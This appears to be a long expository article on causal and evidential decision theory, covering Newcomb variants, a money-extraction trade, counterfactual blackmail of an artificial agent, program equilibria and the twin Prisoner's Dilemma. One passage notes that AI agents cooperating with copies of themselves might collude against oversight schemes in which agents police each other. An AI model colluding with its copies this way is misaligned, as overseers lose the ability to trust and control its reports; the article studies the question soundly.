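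*New paper* (2017), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares worked, goes further and claims that a CDT agent will give up any amount of utility to flee. This is an exaggeration if the value of survival is finite. With the 99% predictor, staying becomes stable once the journey lowers utility by 0.98 or more. But the loss an agent may accept is still very large. If the journey lowers utility by 0.9, the acts balance at an r of about 0.04, and an agent at equilibrium may pick Aleppo, giving up nine tenths of the value of its life for a 1% chance of survival.

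Schwarz's *Dicing with death* discusses Ahmed's case of the same name, which has the reverse problem, because CDT seems to reject a coin toss worth paying for. For a small fee, the agent can let a coin choose the city, and Death can't predict how the coin will land. Paying raises the chance of survival from about 0 to 1/2. But Death must be in one of the two cities, so whatever the agent believes, at least one city seems to offer a chance of survival of 1/2 or more. CDT therefore ranks going straight to that city at least as high as tossing the coin, and strictly higher once the fee is included.

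### Extracting money from a CDT agent

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) use the same structure to design a trade that a CDT agent accepts at an expected loss. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. Buyer and seller both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

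Whichever box the buyer takes, it contains money with probability 0.25. The seller's expected gain is

1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.25

and the buyer expects to lose the same amount. EDT therefore recommends refusing.

For CDT, let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted a purchase of box 1 or box 2, and let p₀ be the probability that she predicted a refusal. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. The CDT value of buying that box is at least

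0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.50

so CDT recommends buying a box. Deliberating to an equilibrium doesn't help. The buyer becomes equally confident of taking either box, still values each purchase at $0.50 or more, and loses $0.25 on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer knows he will follow CDT on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25, so he pays. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers. He would also pay if he followed EDT on Monday but knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday, so the problem seems to lie in how CDT evaluates Tuesday's choice.

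The seller only has to predict the buyer better than chance, which weakens the defence that nobody could predict a CDT agent well enough. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still expects to gain at least $0.05, while the seller expects to make about $0.055. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a rock-paper-scissors program had won 61% more rounds than it lost against human players, over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly.

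The buyer could toss a coin that the seller can't predict, which would earn him $0.50 on average. But CDT never strictly prefers the coin to the better-looking box, so it doesn't require him to toss it. The seller could also watch for coin tosses and empty both boxes if she sees one. CDT would then recommend against tossing the coin, and the buyer would be back in the original problem.

Some causal theorists might defend accepting the loss by arguing that an agent's perspective can reasonably change over time. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem studies the agent, CDT recommends paying to commit to one-boxing, and afterwards it recommends two-boxing. The change makes sense because the agent has lost its influence over the box. But the buyer loses no influence between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday. The defence therefore seems much weaker here, and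 it doesn't apply to the version with a single choice.

Another response is to require an act to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best by CDT's standards to an agent who is certain of choosing it. No act is ratifiable in this problem. An agent who is certain of buying box 1 should prefer box 2, and vice versa. An agent who is certain of refusing should expect money in both boxes and so want to buy one.

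Solomon appeals to risk aversion in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, which discusses the Frustrater, a closely related case by Spencer and Wells. In the seller's game, a buyer at equilibrium sees roughly even chances of gaining $2 and losing $1. A sufficiently risk-averse buyer would refuse this bet, but he would also refuse the same bet on a fair coin, which really is worth $0.50 on average. Risk aversion therefore doesn't distinguish the bad bet from the good one.

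Oesterheld and Conitzer find a version of CDT with several probability distributions more promising. Suppose the buyer considers two distributions, one in which box 1 is empty with probability 0.75 and one in which box 2 is empty with the same probability. If he judges each act by its worst expected value, each box is worth −$0.25, so he buys neither. He would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is better under every distribution. However, he no longer follows the ordinary rule of maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities.

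### Evidence about the outcome of the choice

So far, the agent's beliefs have changed because of what it expected to do. An agent could also learn about the result of its choice before making it, for example from a reliable oracle. Philosophers call such choices exotic. Stern shows in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* that in these cases a modeller has to decide how to combine the evidence with the intervention.

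In one of his examples, smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs:

S → B → C

An oracle tells the agent that its lungs will blacken. Stern thinks the agent may as well smoke, because the damage will happen anyway. Among older versions of CDT, Sobel's gives the agent a reason to abstain, while Lewis's favours smoking.

In causal modelling, the answer depends on whether the agent intervenes or conditions first, a point Stern credits to Hitchcock. Suppose lungs blacken with probability 0.9 in smokers and 0.1 in others, and cancer has probability 0.5 with blackened lungs and 0.1 without. As before, smoking adds 1 and cancer subtracts 10. If the agent intervenes on S first and then conditions on blackened lungs, the probability of cancer is 0.5 for both acts, so smoking is worth −4 and abstaining −5.

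Now reverse the order, with the structural equation

B := 1 if u < 0.1 + 0.8S, otherwise 0

and an agent that at first thinks it equally likely to smoke or abstain. Learning that B = 1 raises the probability that its lungs would blacken even without smoking from 0.1 to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If the agent then intervenes to abstain, the probability of cancer is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. Abstaining is now worth −1.8, while smoking is still worth −4. This calculation gives a probability of 0.8 to the agent's lungs staying clear, although the oracle has ruled that out. Hitchcock therefore recommends intervening first.

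### Stern's revised rule

Intervening first is not always enough. Stern adds a gene, G, that tends to blacken the lungs but also protects against cancer:

S → B → C

B ← G → C

Suppose half the population has the gene, and that lungs blacken with probability 0.9 in anyone who smokes or has the gene, and with probability 0.1 in everyone else. If a person's lungs are blackened, the probability of cancer is 0.2 with the gene and 0.6 without it. The oracle again says that the agent's lungs will blacken.

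If the agent smokes, its blackened lungs are no evidence about the gene, and the probability of cancer is 0.4. If it abstains, the gene probably explains the blackening, so the probability of having the gene rises to 0.9 and the probability of cancer is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24. The agent therefore seems to have a reason to abstain, but only because abstaining is evidence of a protective gene that it can't influence.

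B is a common effect of S and G, so learning B correlates them. In Evidential Blackmail, the message likewise correlated the scandal with the agent's disposition, but cutting the arrow into the act removed the problem because the message came before the act. B comes after the act, so the correlation remains after the cut.

Stern's solution is to treat the evidence as an intervention too. The agent sets B to "blackened", which removes the arrows from S and G to B. The gene's probability then stays at 0.5 whichever act the agent chooses.

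| Calculation | Cancer if the agent smokes | Cancer if it abstains | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervene on S, then condition on B | 0.40 | 0.24 | −3.0 | −2.4 |
| Intervene on both S and B | 0.40 | 0.40 | −3.0 | −4.0 |

The drawback is that the agent no longer updates simply by conditioning on what it has learned. The oracle said only that its lungs would blacken, not that the cause would be unconnected with its genes or its choice. In another of Stern's examples, a burglar will break down the door of one house chosen at random from 1,000. A crystal ball shows you that your door will be down tomorrow, and you could kick it down yourself. If you don't, a burglary is very likely, but the revised rule gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000 whether you kick the door or not. The rule therefore recommends not kicking the door, to avoid hurting your foot, but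 it relies on a probability that you shouldn't believe.

Stern accepts this gap between belief and deliberation. He draws on Frank Ramsey's view that deliberating agents should treat their own choice as irrelevant to anything they regard as settled. Ordinarily only the past is settled, and intervening on the act is enough to make the choice irrelevant to it. An oracle also settles part of the future, so the agent has to cut more arrows. Stern acknowledges that the need to abandon ordinary updating might be the start of a new argument against CDT.

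The rule also gives no unique answer when the evidence is vague. If the oracle says that the agent's lungs will blacken but not how badly, several sets of probabilities are consistent with the graph, and Stern needs a further principle to choose between them.

In some everyday cases, though, intervening on the evidence is the right way to update. Suppose a medical test shows that your lungs are already black, and you know they will stay that way. In a published model, the only variable for your lungs may be their future state, with an arrow from smoking. Your lungs will be black whatever you choose now, so the right update sets that variable to black and cuts the arrow.

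### When foreknowledge makes a choice unstable

Arntzenius uses foreknowledge to argue against EDT. An agent has to bet on either the Yankees or the Red Sox in baseball, and thinks the Yankees have a 0.9 chance of winning. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor announces whether the agent will win it. Given either announcement, EDT recommends the Red Sox, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. An agent that follows EDT therefore loses an average of $0.70 per bet. A CDT agent that keeps its probability for the Yankees at 0.9 bets on them every time and gains an average of $0.70.

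Arntzenius assumes that the CDT agent has no credences about which bet it will make. Without this assumption, the problem can become unstable. Suppose the predictor announces that the agent will lose its bet. If the agent expects to back the Yankees, it infers that the Red Sox will win and should back them instead. If it expects to back the Red Sox, it should switch to the Yankees. This is Death in Damascus again. It fits Gallow's argument in *Decision and foreknowledge* that foreknowledge creates no new problems for CDT, and that some of the supposedly new problems are old ones in another form.

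Stern's rule can keep the probability of a Yankees win at 0.9, because it treats the announced loss as independent of the game. But its recommendation then depends on which variables the modeller draws as direct causes of the payoff, U. If they are the bet and the game, the agent should back the Yankees, for an expected $0.70. If they are the bet and its result, forcing a loss costs the agent $2 on the Yankees and $1 on the Red Sox, so the agent should back the Red Sox. The two graphs give the same payoffs unless someone intervenes on the bet's result.

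## Intervening on a policy, a program or a decision theory

In Newcomb's problem and the seller's trade, CDT agents do badly because someone has acted on a prediction that the agent's act can't influence. One response is to keep ordinary causal graphs but intervene further upstream, on something the predictor or opponent responds to, such as the agent's policy, the program that produces its acts, or the decision theory it follows. CDT's recommendation then often changes, but critics reply that choosing a good policy is a different problem from choosing a good act.

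### Transparent Newcomb

In Transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes. MacDermott and colleagues use a version in which the predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box after seeing that it is full. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time.

An agent that sees a full box gets $1,000,000 by taking only that box or $1,001,000 by taking both. An agent that sees an empty box gets nothing or $1,000. Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in either case. The choice is no longer evidence about whether the million is there, because the agent can see the answer. CDT and EDT therefore both recommend two-boxing.

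A policy gives an act for a full box and an act for an empty one, so there are four policies. As before, Π(A) is the agent's policy and F is whether the box is full. The graph is

Π(A) → F → U

Π(A) → A → U

F → A

An intervention on Π(A) changes the probability that the box is full, which an intervention on A can't do.

| Policy | Probability that the box is full | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
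| One-box either way | 0.99 | $990,000 |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | 0.99 | $990,010 |
| Two-box either way | 0.01 | $11,000 |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | 0.01 | $10,010 |

Agents that follow CDT or EDT average $11,000. If they could bind themselves in advance to take one box when it is full, they would average $990,010, so both theories recommend accepting such a commitment. Policy-level CDT goes further. It tells the agent to find the policy π with the highest value of

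EU(π) = Σ P(o | do(Π(A) = π)) × U(o)

and then to act on it, whether or not anything binds the agent to do so.

Many people seem to reason this way without having a name for it. Schwarz found that many of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class also favoured one-boxing when both boxes were transparent, so they weren't following EDT.

### Why the agent must not condition on what it sees

Choosing a policy instead of an act doesn't by itself make the agent one-box. Suppose the agent sees a full box and conditions on this before it compares policies. The box is then full with probability 1 under every policy, so taking one box when it is full is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,001,000. The agent two-boxes, as it would under ordinary CDT, because the policy could influence the million only through F, which the agent now treats as settled.

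The agent therefore has to compare policies using the probabilities it had before it looked. It uses what it sees only to find out which act the chosen policy prescribes. MacDermott and colleagues call this "updatelessness" rather than "policy selection" because choosing a policy while conditioning on the observation rarely changes the result.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent loses nothing by choosing policies. A policy can make the act depend on the observation in any way, so an agent that chooses policies can always imitate one that conditions on its observations, but not the other way round. The agent loses nothing on average over everything it might observe, but it can still lose in a particular case. An agent that sees a full box has to leave $1,000 behind, even though it knows it could take the money and keep the million.

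### Counterfactual Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein use blackmail to make the same point. A researcher who can predict an artificial agent perfectly from its source code has written a virus that would crash the stock market, costing the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the agent can stop it only by paying the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if the agent is almost certain to pay.

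Once the researcher has released the virus, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million, so CDT recommends paying. The researcher can foresee this and therefore releases the virus. If the agent's policy is to refuse, the researcher never releases it and the agent loses nothing. Policy-level CDT therefore recommends refusing, but only if the agent doesn't condition on having seen the virus.

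The result doesn't require a perfect predictor. Suppose the researcher always releases the virus against agents that would pay, and releases it by mistake against a fraction v of those that would refuse. A policy of paying loses $100 million and a policy of refusing loses $150v million on average, so refusing is better if v is below 2/3. If the virus is released by mistake against an agent with the refusing policy, the agent has to accept a loss of $150 million when it could have lost $100 million by paying.

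Soares and Fallenstein then change the timing in Retro Blackmail, where the researcher has a copy of the agent's original source code and the agent can modify itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher uses the copy to predict whether the agent will modify itself and whether it will pay. Policy-level CDT still recommends paying, because nothing the agent does now can influence what the copy would do. If the agent is sure that the copy would not choose to become a refuser, the agent expects blackmail whatever it does, and would even pay $49 million to avoid being changed into a refuser.

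So the intervention helps only if the policy influences the prediction. This also matters in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor studied a predisposition T and the agent adopted its policy later, then the policy is one more effect of T:

Π(A) ← T → F

Intervening on the policy Π(A) cuts the arrow into it from T and leaves the probability of the million unchanged, so policy-level CDT two-boxes. MacDermott and colleagues get one-boxing because they draw the prediction as an effect of the policy. A modeller who copies their graph should check that the policy does cause the prediction in the problem as described.

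### Six decision theories

MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories by two features. The first is how the theory calculates expected utility, which can be by conditioning, by intervening in an ordinary causal graph, or by intervening in a logical-causal model, where the output of a computation influences every place the computation is run. The second is whether the theory evaluates acts given what the agent has observed ("updateful") or evaluates policies without conditioning on observations ("updateless"). Combining these options gives six theories, including functional decision theory (FDT).

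| Theory | Method | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the act and the observations | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Intervenes on the act, given the observations | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | As CDT, in a logical-causal model | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Conditions on the policy | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
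| Updateless CDT | Intervenes on the policy | One-box | One-box | Defect |
| FDT | As updateless CDT, in a logical-causal model | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT is the policy-level CDT described above. It still defects against a twin, an opponent with identical source code. Neither twin observes anything before choosing, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. The shared code is a common cause of the two policies:

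Π(A) ← code → Π(O)

Intervening on Π(A) cuts the arrow into it from the code and leaves the twin's policy unchanged, so defecting is better than cooperating by 1, as in the worked Prisoner's Dilemma.

An intervention on the code would change both policies. Soares and Fallenstein describe a CDT agent that is about to be copied and will then play against its copy. Before the copying, CDT recommends that the agent rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and each will get 2 instead of 1. After the copying, CDT recommends against the same change, because the change would affect only one of them.

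The theories also differ in what an agent would need to know to apply them. An agent using updateless CDT could in principle learn the probabilities from a trial that randomly assigned decision rules, rather than acts, to similar agents. Nobody knows how to run the corresponding experiment for a logical-causal model. An agent using updateless EDT needs only records of how agents with different policies fared. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to give different recommendations only in cases like the smoking lesion.

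Evidential Blackmail, which is not in their table, fits this view. Ordinary EDT pays the researcher, but updateless EDT refuses, because agents disposed to refuse lose far less on average.

### When a transparent problem is well defined

Some versions of Transparent Newcomb have a simpler rule, in which the predictor fills the box if and only if it predicts that the agent will one-box. This rule can contradict the claim that the predictor is accurate, because some agents would make either prediction wrong. For example, an agent might one-box only when the box is empty. If the predictor expects this agent to one-box, it fills the box and the agent takes both. If it expects the agent to two-box, it leaves the box empty and the agent takes only the empty box.

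The graph for this version has a loop, because the act influences the prediction, the prediction determines whether the box is full, and the agent sees the box before acting. Replacing influence with correlation doesn't help, since this agent would also falsify the claim that the box is full in 99% of cases where someone one-boxes. Christopher Meacham avoids the problem by forbidding such policies. MacDermott and colleagues instead require an accurate prediction to depend on the agent's decision rule, not on its decision. The rule doesn't change with what the agent sees, so the loop disappears. The modeller can then combine any probabilities for the prediction given the rule with any probabilities for the act given the prediction.

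Their version of Transparent Newcomb meets this condition because the predictor predicts only what the agent would do on seeing a full box. The troublesome policy is the last one in the table of winnings. The predictor usually foresees that an agent with this policy would take both boxes if the second were full, so it leaves the second box empty. The agent then takes only the empty box and gets nothing, but the prediction is still correct.

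### Programs that read each other

An opponent that can read the agent's code can respond to it without any insight into psychology. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, imagines a tournament with the same payoffs as the worked example, in which each program receives its opponent's text before choosing. His MIRROR program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Suppose five copies of MIRROR and five copies of a program that always defects enter, and each plays every other once. A defector gets 1 in each of its nine games, totalling 9. A copy of MIRROR gets 2 in each of four games and 1 in each of five, totalling 13.

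A program can't recognise a copy of itself by storing its whole text, because the stored text would have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard solves this with a program in two parts, a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The program uses the quoted part to check both halves of the opponent's text. He includes a 37-line version in BASIC. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea to an unpublished 1984 paper by McAfee, which Howard discovered as his own paper was going to press.

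Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, made it the basis of a solution concept. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs. Its causal structure is

agent's program → A ← opponent's program

agent's program → O ← opponent's program

with arrows from A and O to U as before. The agent's program influences the opponent's act because the opponent's program reads it.

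Suppose the opponent submits "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect". If the agent submits the same program, both cooperate and the agent gets 2. If the agent submits anything else, the opponent defects, so the agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The agent can't do better by switching programs, so the pair of identical programs is an equilibrium.

In the same graph, do(A = D) would give the agent 3, because it changes the agent's act after both programs have read each other. But no program the agent could submit has this effect, because a program that defects here has to differ from the opponent's, and the opponent's program detects the difference. Ordinary CDT can therefore recommend submitting the cooperative program, for the same reason it recommends cooperating when the opponent sees the first move.

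Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. If the agent thinks the opponent will submit the cooperative program with probability q and a program that always defects otherwise, submitting the cooperative program is worth 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q. Always defecting is worth 1, so even a small q favours the cooperative program.

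The difficulty is that q has to be the probability of exactly the same text. Howard notes that adding a few spaces creates a new type of program that recognises itself but not the original. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) makes the same point about adding a comment. Two players who submit differently worded versions of the cooperative program get 1 each.

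Tennenholtz also proves that program equilibria can produce any payoffs that the players could get by choosing their acts independently, with or without randomising, as long as each player gets at least as much as the others could hold them down to. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is 1. The programs play the strategies that produce these payoffs and punish any player whose program differs. In one such equilibrium, the agent always cooperates and the opponent cooperates half the time, for payoffs of 1 and 2.5. As in the Stag Hunt, an agent using CDT needs some further reason to expect one equilibrium over another.

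### Programs that tolerate differences

Howard suggests comparing only the subroutines the programs use for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Another approach is to simulate the opponent, but two programs that simulate each other may never finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that avoids this. With a small probability ε it cooperates without simulating, and otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without simulating further, each level copies the one below, and both players cooperate. A program that always defects gets 1 + 2ε against this program, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation if ε is below 1/2.

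Duclaux and colleagues discuss a program that cooperates only if it can find a mathematical proof, no longer than a set limit, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Critch and co-workers showed that two copies of this program cooperate if the limit is high enough, although each seems to have to wait for a proof about the other.

In all these cases someone outside the game chooses a program and can't change it afterwards. Howard imagines a fast program that always has time to work out what a slower program will do, and then does the same. The slow program effectively faces Newcomb's problem, and its author should make it cooperate. The author's choice clearly influences the fast program. It is less clear whether the slow program itself has this influence when it acts, and one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about this.

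### Making the decision theory a variable

Sjölander intervenes on the decision theory itself. He adds two variables to a structural causal model: D, the theory the agent follows, and M, the agent's own model of the situation. He then imagines a policy-maker who could make a whole population follow one theory, perhaps through education, and ranks theories by the average utility that would result, E[U | do(D = d)].

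He also proposes a new theory, personal decision theory (PDT). In a structural model, each agent is represented by one complete setting of the background factors. PDT chooses the act with the best effect for that particular agent, whereas CDT chooses the act with the best average effect across the population. Suppose 60% of people would be well off only if they smoked and 40% only if they abstained, and being well off is worth 1. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes and the average is 0.6. Under PDT, the 60% smoke, the 40% abstain, and the average is 1.

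Sjölander's theorems rest on two assumptions. The first is that agents have correct models of whatever their theory tells them to maximise. The second is that the decision theory affects utility only through the act, which would be false if, for instance, following CDT made people unhappily introspective. He proves the following:

- If the first assumption holds, everyone who follows CDT chooses the same act, and so does everyone who follows EDT.
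- If both hold, CDT does at least as well as any theory that gives everyone the same act, including EDT.
- If both hold, PDT does at least as well as any theory at all.

With no side effects, a theory that gives everyone act a produces an average utility of E[U | do(A = a)], and CDT chooses the a that maximises this. PDT chooses the best act for each agent separately, so no other rule can produce a higher average utility.

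The theorem about PDT shows the value of knowing one's own circumstances, as the students with inclinations towards one school knew theirs, more than it shows an advantage of PDT over CDT. A correct model for PDT specifies exactly what every act would bring about for each agent, and an agent who knew that much and followed CDT would choose the same act.

### When CDT wins Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption if the predictor can detect the agent's decision theory, because the theory then affects the prediction as well as the act. The theorem about PDT no longer applies. Let x be the small prize and z the large one. A theory's average payoff is

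x × P(two-box | do(D = d)) + z × [1 − P(predicts two-boxing | do(D = d))]

CDT and PDT both recommend two-boxing. EDT recommends one-boxing if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing prediction rises when the population's theory changes from EDT to CDT. The change gains x and costs zΔ on average, so CDT does better only if

Δ < x/z

With the usual prizes, x/z is 0.001. If Δ is 0.01, following CDT gains $1,000 from the transparent box and loses $10,000 on average from the opaque one. If Δ is zero, following CDT gains $1,000 overall.

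The predictor's record doesn't reveal Δ. A predictor that relies on age and education might be right 99% of the time because those traits influence which theory people adopt. Converting everyone to EDT would then leave the predictions unchanged and cost each convert $1,000. If the predictor instead reads eye movements or brain activity that the theory influences, Δ could be close to 1. The distinction between observing and intervening therefore applies to theories as well as acts.

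A theory that randomises could do better than either. If the predictor predicts two-boxing only for agents who two-box more than half the time, an agent who two-boxes exactly half the time always gets the million and averages $1,000,500.

### The best policy and the best act

A causal theorist can accept these calculations, since ordinary CDT also recommends committing to one-boxing before the predictor studies the agent. But after the prediction, the agent can no longer choose what the predictor responded to. The best policy may then prescribe an act that makes the agent worse off, because the predictor rewards the policy, not the act.

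One-boxers often reply to two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), the two-boxers answer that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". They never had a choice about having a million, because the box was already empty. Schwarz compares the taunt to a dinner where the host offers excellent food to people who endorse CDT and rotten meat or stale bread to those who endorse EDT. The better meal is no evidence for CDT, because the two groups didn't have the same choices.

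The taunt is also an awkward argument for EDT, because followers of both EDT and CDT average $11,000 in Transparent Newcomb, while agents that leave the visible $1,000 behind average about $990,000.

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells develops Lewis's answer with a case called Bluecomb. An observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the agent seems to have blue eyes, and leaves it empty otherwise. Every month Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only the opaque box, and Green, who has green eyes, takes both boxes. Blue gets $1,000,000 most months and Green gets $1,000, but Blue could have had $1,000 more each time, while Green could not have done better. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is the same, with a neural property in place of blue eyes.

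The comparison between Bluecomb and Newcomb's problem works for the act but is weaker for a policy or a decision theory, because adopting a different theory doesn't change anyone's eye colour but may change what a brain scan shows. In Sjölander's terms, Δ is zero in Bluecomb but could be large in Newcomb's problem. Someone choosing how to educate or program an agent should care about this difference, but an agent standing in front of the boxes can't use it unless its present choice still influences the scan.

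### A case where EDT is poorer

Wells also constructs a case in which everyone has the same opportunities and followers of EDT do worse. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for nothing or pay $3,000 for it, and has to do one or the other. Paying seems absurd, but a predictor has also set a light after predicting whether the agent would pay:

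- If the box contains the cheque and the predictor expected the agent to take it for nothing, the light is on.
- If the box contains the invoice and the predictor expected the agent to pay, the light is off.
- Otherwise a second coin toss determines the light.

The agent can look at the light for free or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it. Suppose the predictor is perfect. If the light is on, paying for the box is conclusive evidence of the cheque, so the agent gains $3,000. Taking the box for free leaves a 1/3 chance of the invoice and has an expected value of about $2,667. If the light is off, paying has an expected value of about −$3,667, while taking the box for free is certain to lose $4,000. So EDT recommends paying for the box whatever the light shows.

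An agent that follows EDT can foresee that if it looked at the light, it would pay for the box and lose $2,000 on average. It therefore pays $2,000 not to look and then takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. An agent that follows CDT looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. Both find the cheque half the time, so Wells concludes that the difference in their results must come from their decisions.

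Followers of EDT would avoid the loss if they could bind themselves to look and then take the box for nothing. Wells replies that followers of CDT can't bind themselves either and still do better. But followers of updateless EDT would carry out that plan without binding themselves, so the example counts only against updateful EDT.

The problem also fails MacDermott and colleagues' condition, because the light depends on a prediction of what the agent will choose after seeing it. An agent that paid only when the light was on would make the predictor wrong at least half the time. In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed objects more broadly that Wells's example can be turned into four different decision problems, and that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each.

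### Whether two-boxers lacked the opportunity

In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) questions the claim that two-boxers never had a chance to get the million. Jones can press M or O, and pressing O pays $1,000. A chip in his brain detects a neural pattern that always occurs before someone chooses M. If the pattern occurs, a man called Black reprograms the machine so that either button pays an extra $1,000,000. Jones never has the pattern, presses O and gets $1,000. This is a Newcomb problem in which pressing M is one-boxing.

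Ahmed argues that Jones had an opportunity to press M, because Black would not have stopped him. But Jones had no opportunity to press M without getting the million, because Black was ready to prevent that. So Jones had an opportunity to get the million. The argument depends on a view from the free will debate, that someone can take away an opportunity merely by being ready to intervene. Ahmed claims only that people who accept this view must give up the two-boxers' defence.

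A causal theorist can reply that Jones would have got nothing if he had pressed M, since the pattern was absent and Black had not changed the machine. This reply depends on an impossible combination, in which Jones chooses M without the pattern that always precedes that choice. CDT also relies on an impossible combination in the bet on whether the agent will raise its arm.

The defence is weaker in the seller's trade, where followers of CDT could have avoided their losses by refusing both boxes, as followers of EDT do. If the seller's prediction depends on the buyer's policy, policy-level CDT also recommends refusing both, because a policy of buying either box loses money on average.

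## Opponents who run the same program

In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponent runs the same program as the agent. The program is deterministic and both copies start from the same inputs, so they must act alike, and both players know this. With the payoffs from the worked example, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Ordinary CDT and policy-level CDT both still recommend defecting.

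People rarely meet exact copies of themselves, but MacDermott and colleagues point out that AI systems have code or weights that others can copy. They add that some proposals for keeping AI systems honest have several agents police each other, in the hope that the agents will all defect. Agents that cooperate with their copies might collude instead.

### The physical graph

The shared source code is a common cause of the two acts:

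A ← code → O

A → U ← O

This is the graph from the worked Prisoner's Dilemma with the code in place of T, except that each player now always follows the common cause. Intervening on A cuts the arrow from the code to A and leaves O unchanged. If p is the probability that the twin cooperates, then under CDT cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, as before. The next table shows the weight each calculation gives each outcome.

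| Outcome | Agent's payoff | Possible? | Weight under do(A = C) | Weight under do(A = D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | Yes | p | 0 |
| Only the agent cooperates | 0 | No | 1 − p | 0 |
| Only the twin cooperates | 3 | No | 0 | p |
| Both defect | 1 | Yes | 0 | 1 − p |

At p = 0.5, half the weight in each calculation falls on an impossible outcome. An agent that knows it will defect has p = 0 and correctly values defecting at 1, but it values cooperating at 0, the payoff for cooperating with a twin that defects. For any p, at least one of the two values depends on a mismatch that the agent knows cannot occur.

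Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator adds 6288 and 1048 and shows 3159, although the sum is still 7336.

### The case for defecting

A causal theorist can accept that the agent and its twin will never act differently and still use the outcomes in which they do to compare the acts. When the agent chooses, the twin's act depends on events in another machine that the agent can't affect, so the dominance argument still applies. A friend who could see what the twin was about to do would hope that the agent defects, whether the twin was about to cooperate or defect.

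The theorist can add that every agent has to imagine impossible worlds when it compares acts, because a deterministic program can produce only one act. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, accepts this but distinguishes worlds that are impossible from worlds that the agent knows to be impossible. Before anyone had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians could reason sensibly about what would follow if it were false. Similarly, an agent that is still deliberating doesn't know whether mutual cooperation or mutual defection is impossible, but it does know that one twin can't cooperate while the other defects.

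This is a real difference, but it may not persuade a causal theorist, because people often suppose things they know to be false. To judge whether braking prevented a crash, we suppose the driver didn't brake, although we know the driver did.

An experiment would not settle the dispute either. Yudkowsky imagines a one-boxer telling a two-boxer to try taking one box. The two-boxer wants a test in which an outside force that the predictor didn't foresee makes the choice. In the twins' case, the one-boxer's test would have the program output "cooperate", and both copies would get 2. The two-boxer's test would force one copy to cooperate while the other defected, and the cooperator would get 0. Each test supports its proposer's theory, because the one-boxer and the two-boxer disagree about what it means to try a different act.

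CDT's values can also be poor forecasts, even when it recommends the right act. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* describes an infection that makes people fond of cats. An agent has a 10% chance of being infected, or 20% given that it pets a certain cat. The cat is healthy, so petting it doesn't cause infection. Being uninfected is worth 100 and petting the cat is worth 1. CDT rightly recommends petting the cat, but it values this at 91, while agents who pet the cat average 81. Similarly, a twin with p = 0.5 expects to get 2 by defecting but gets 1.

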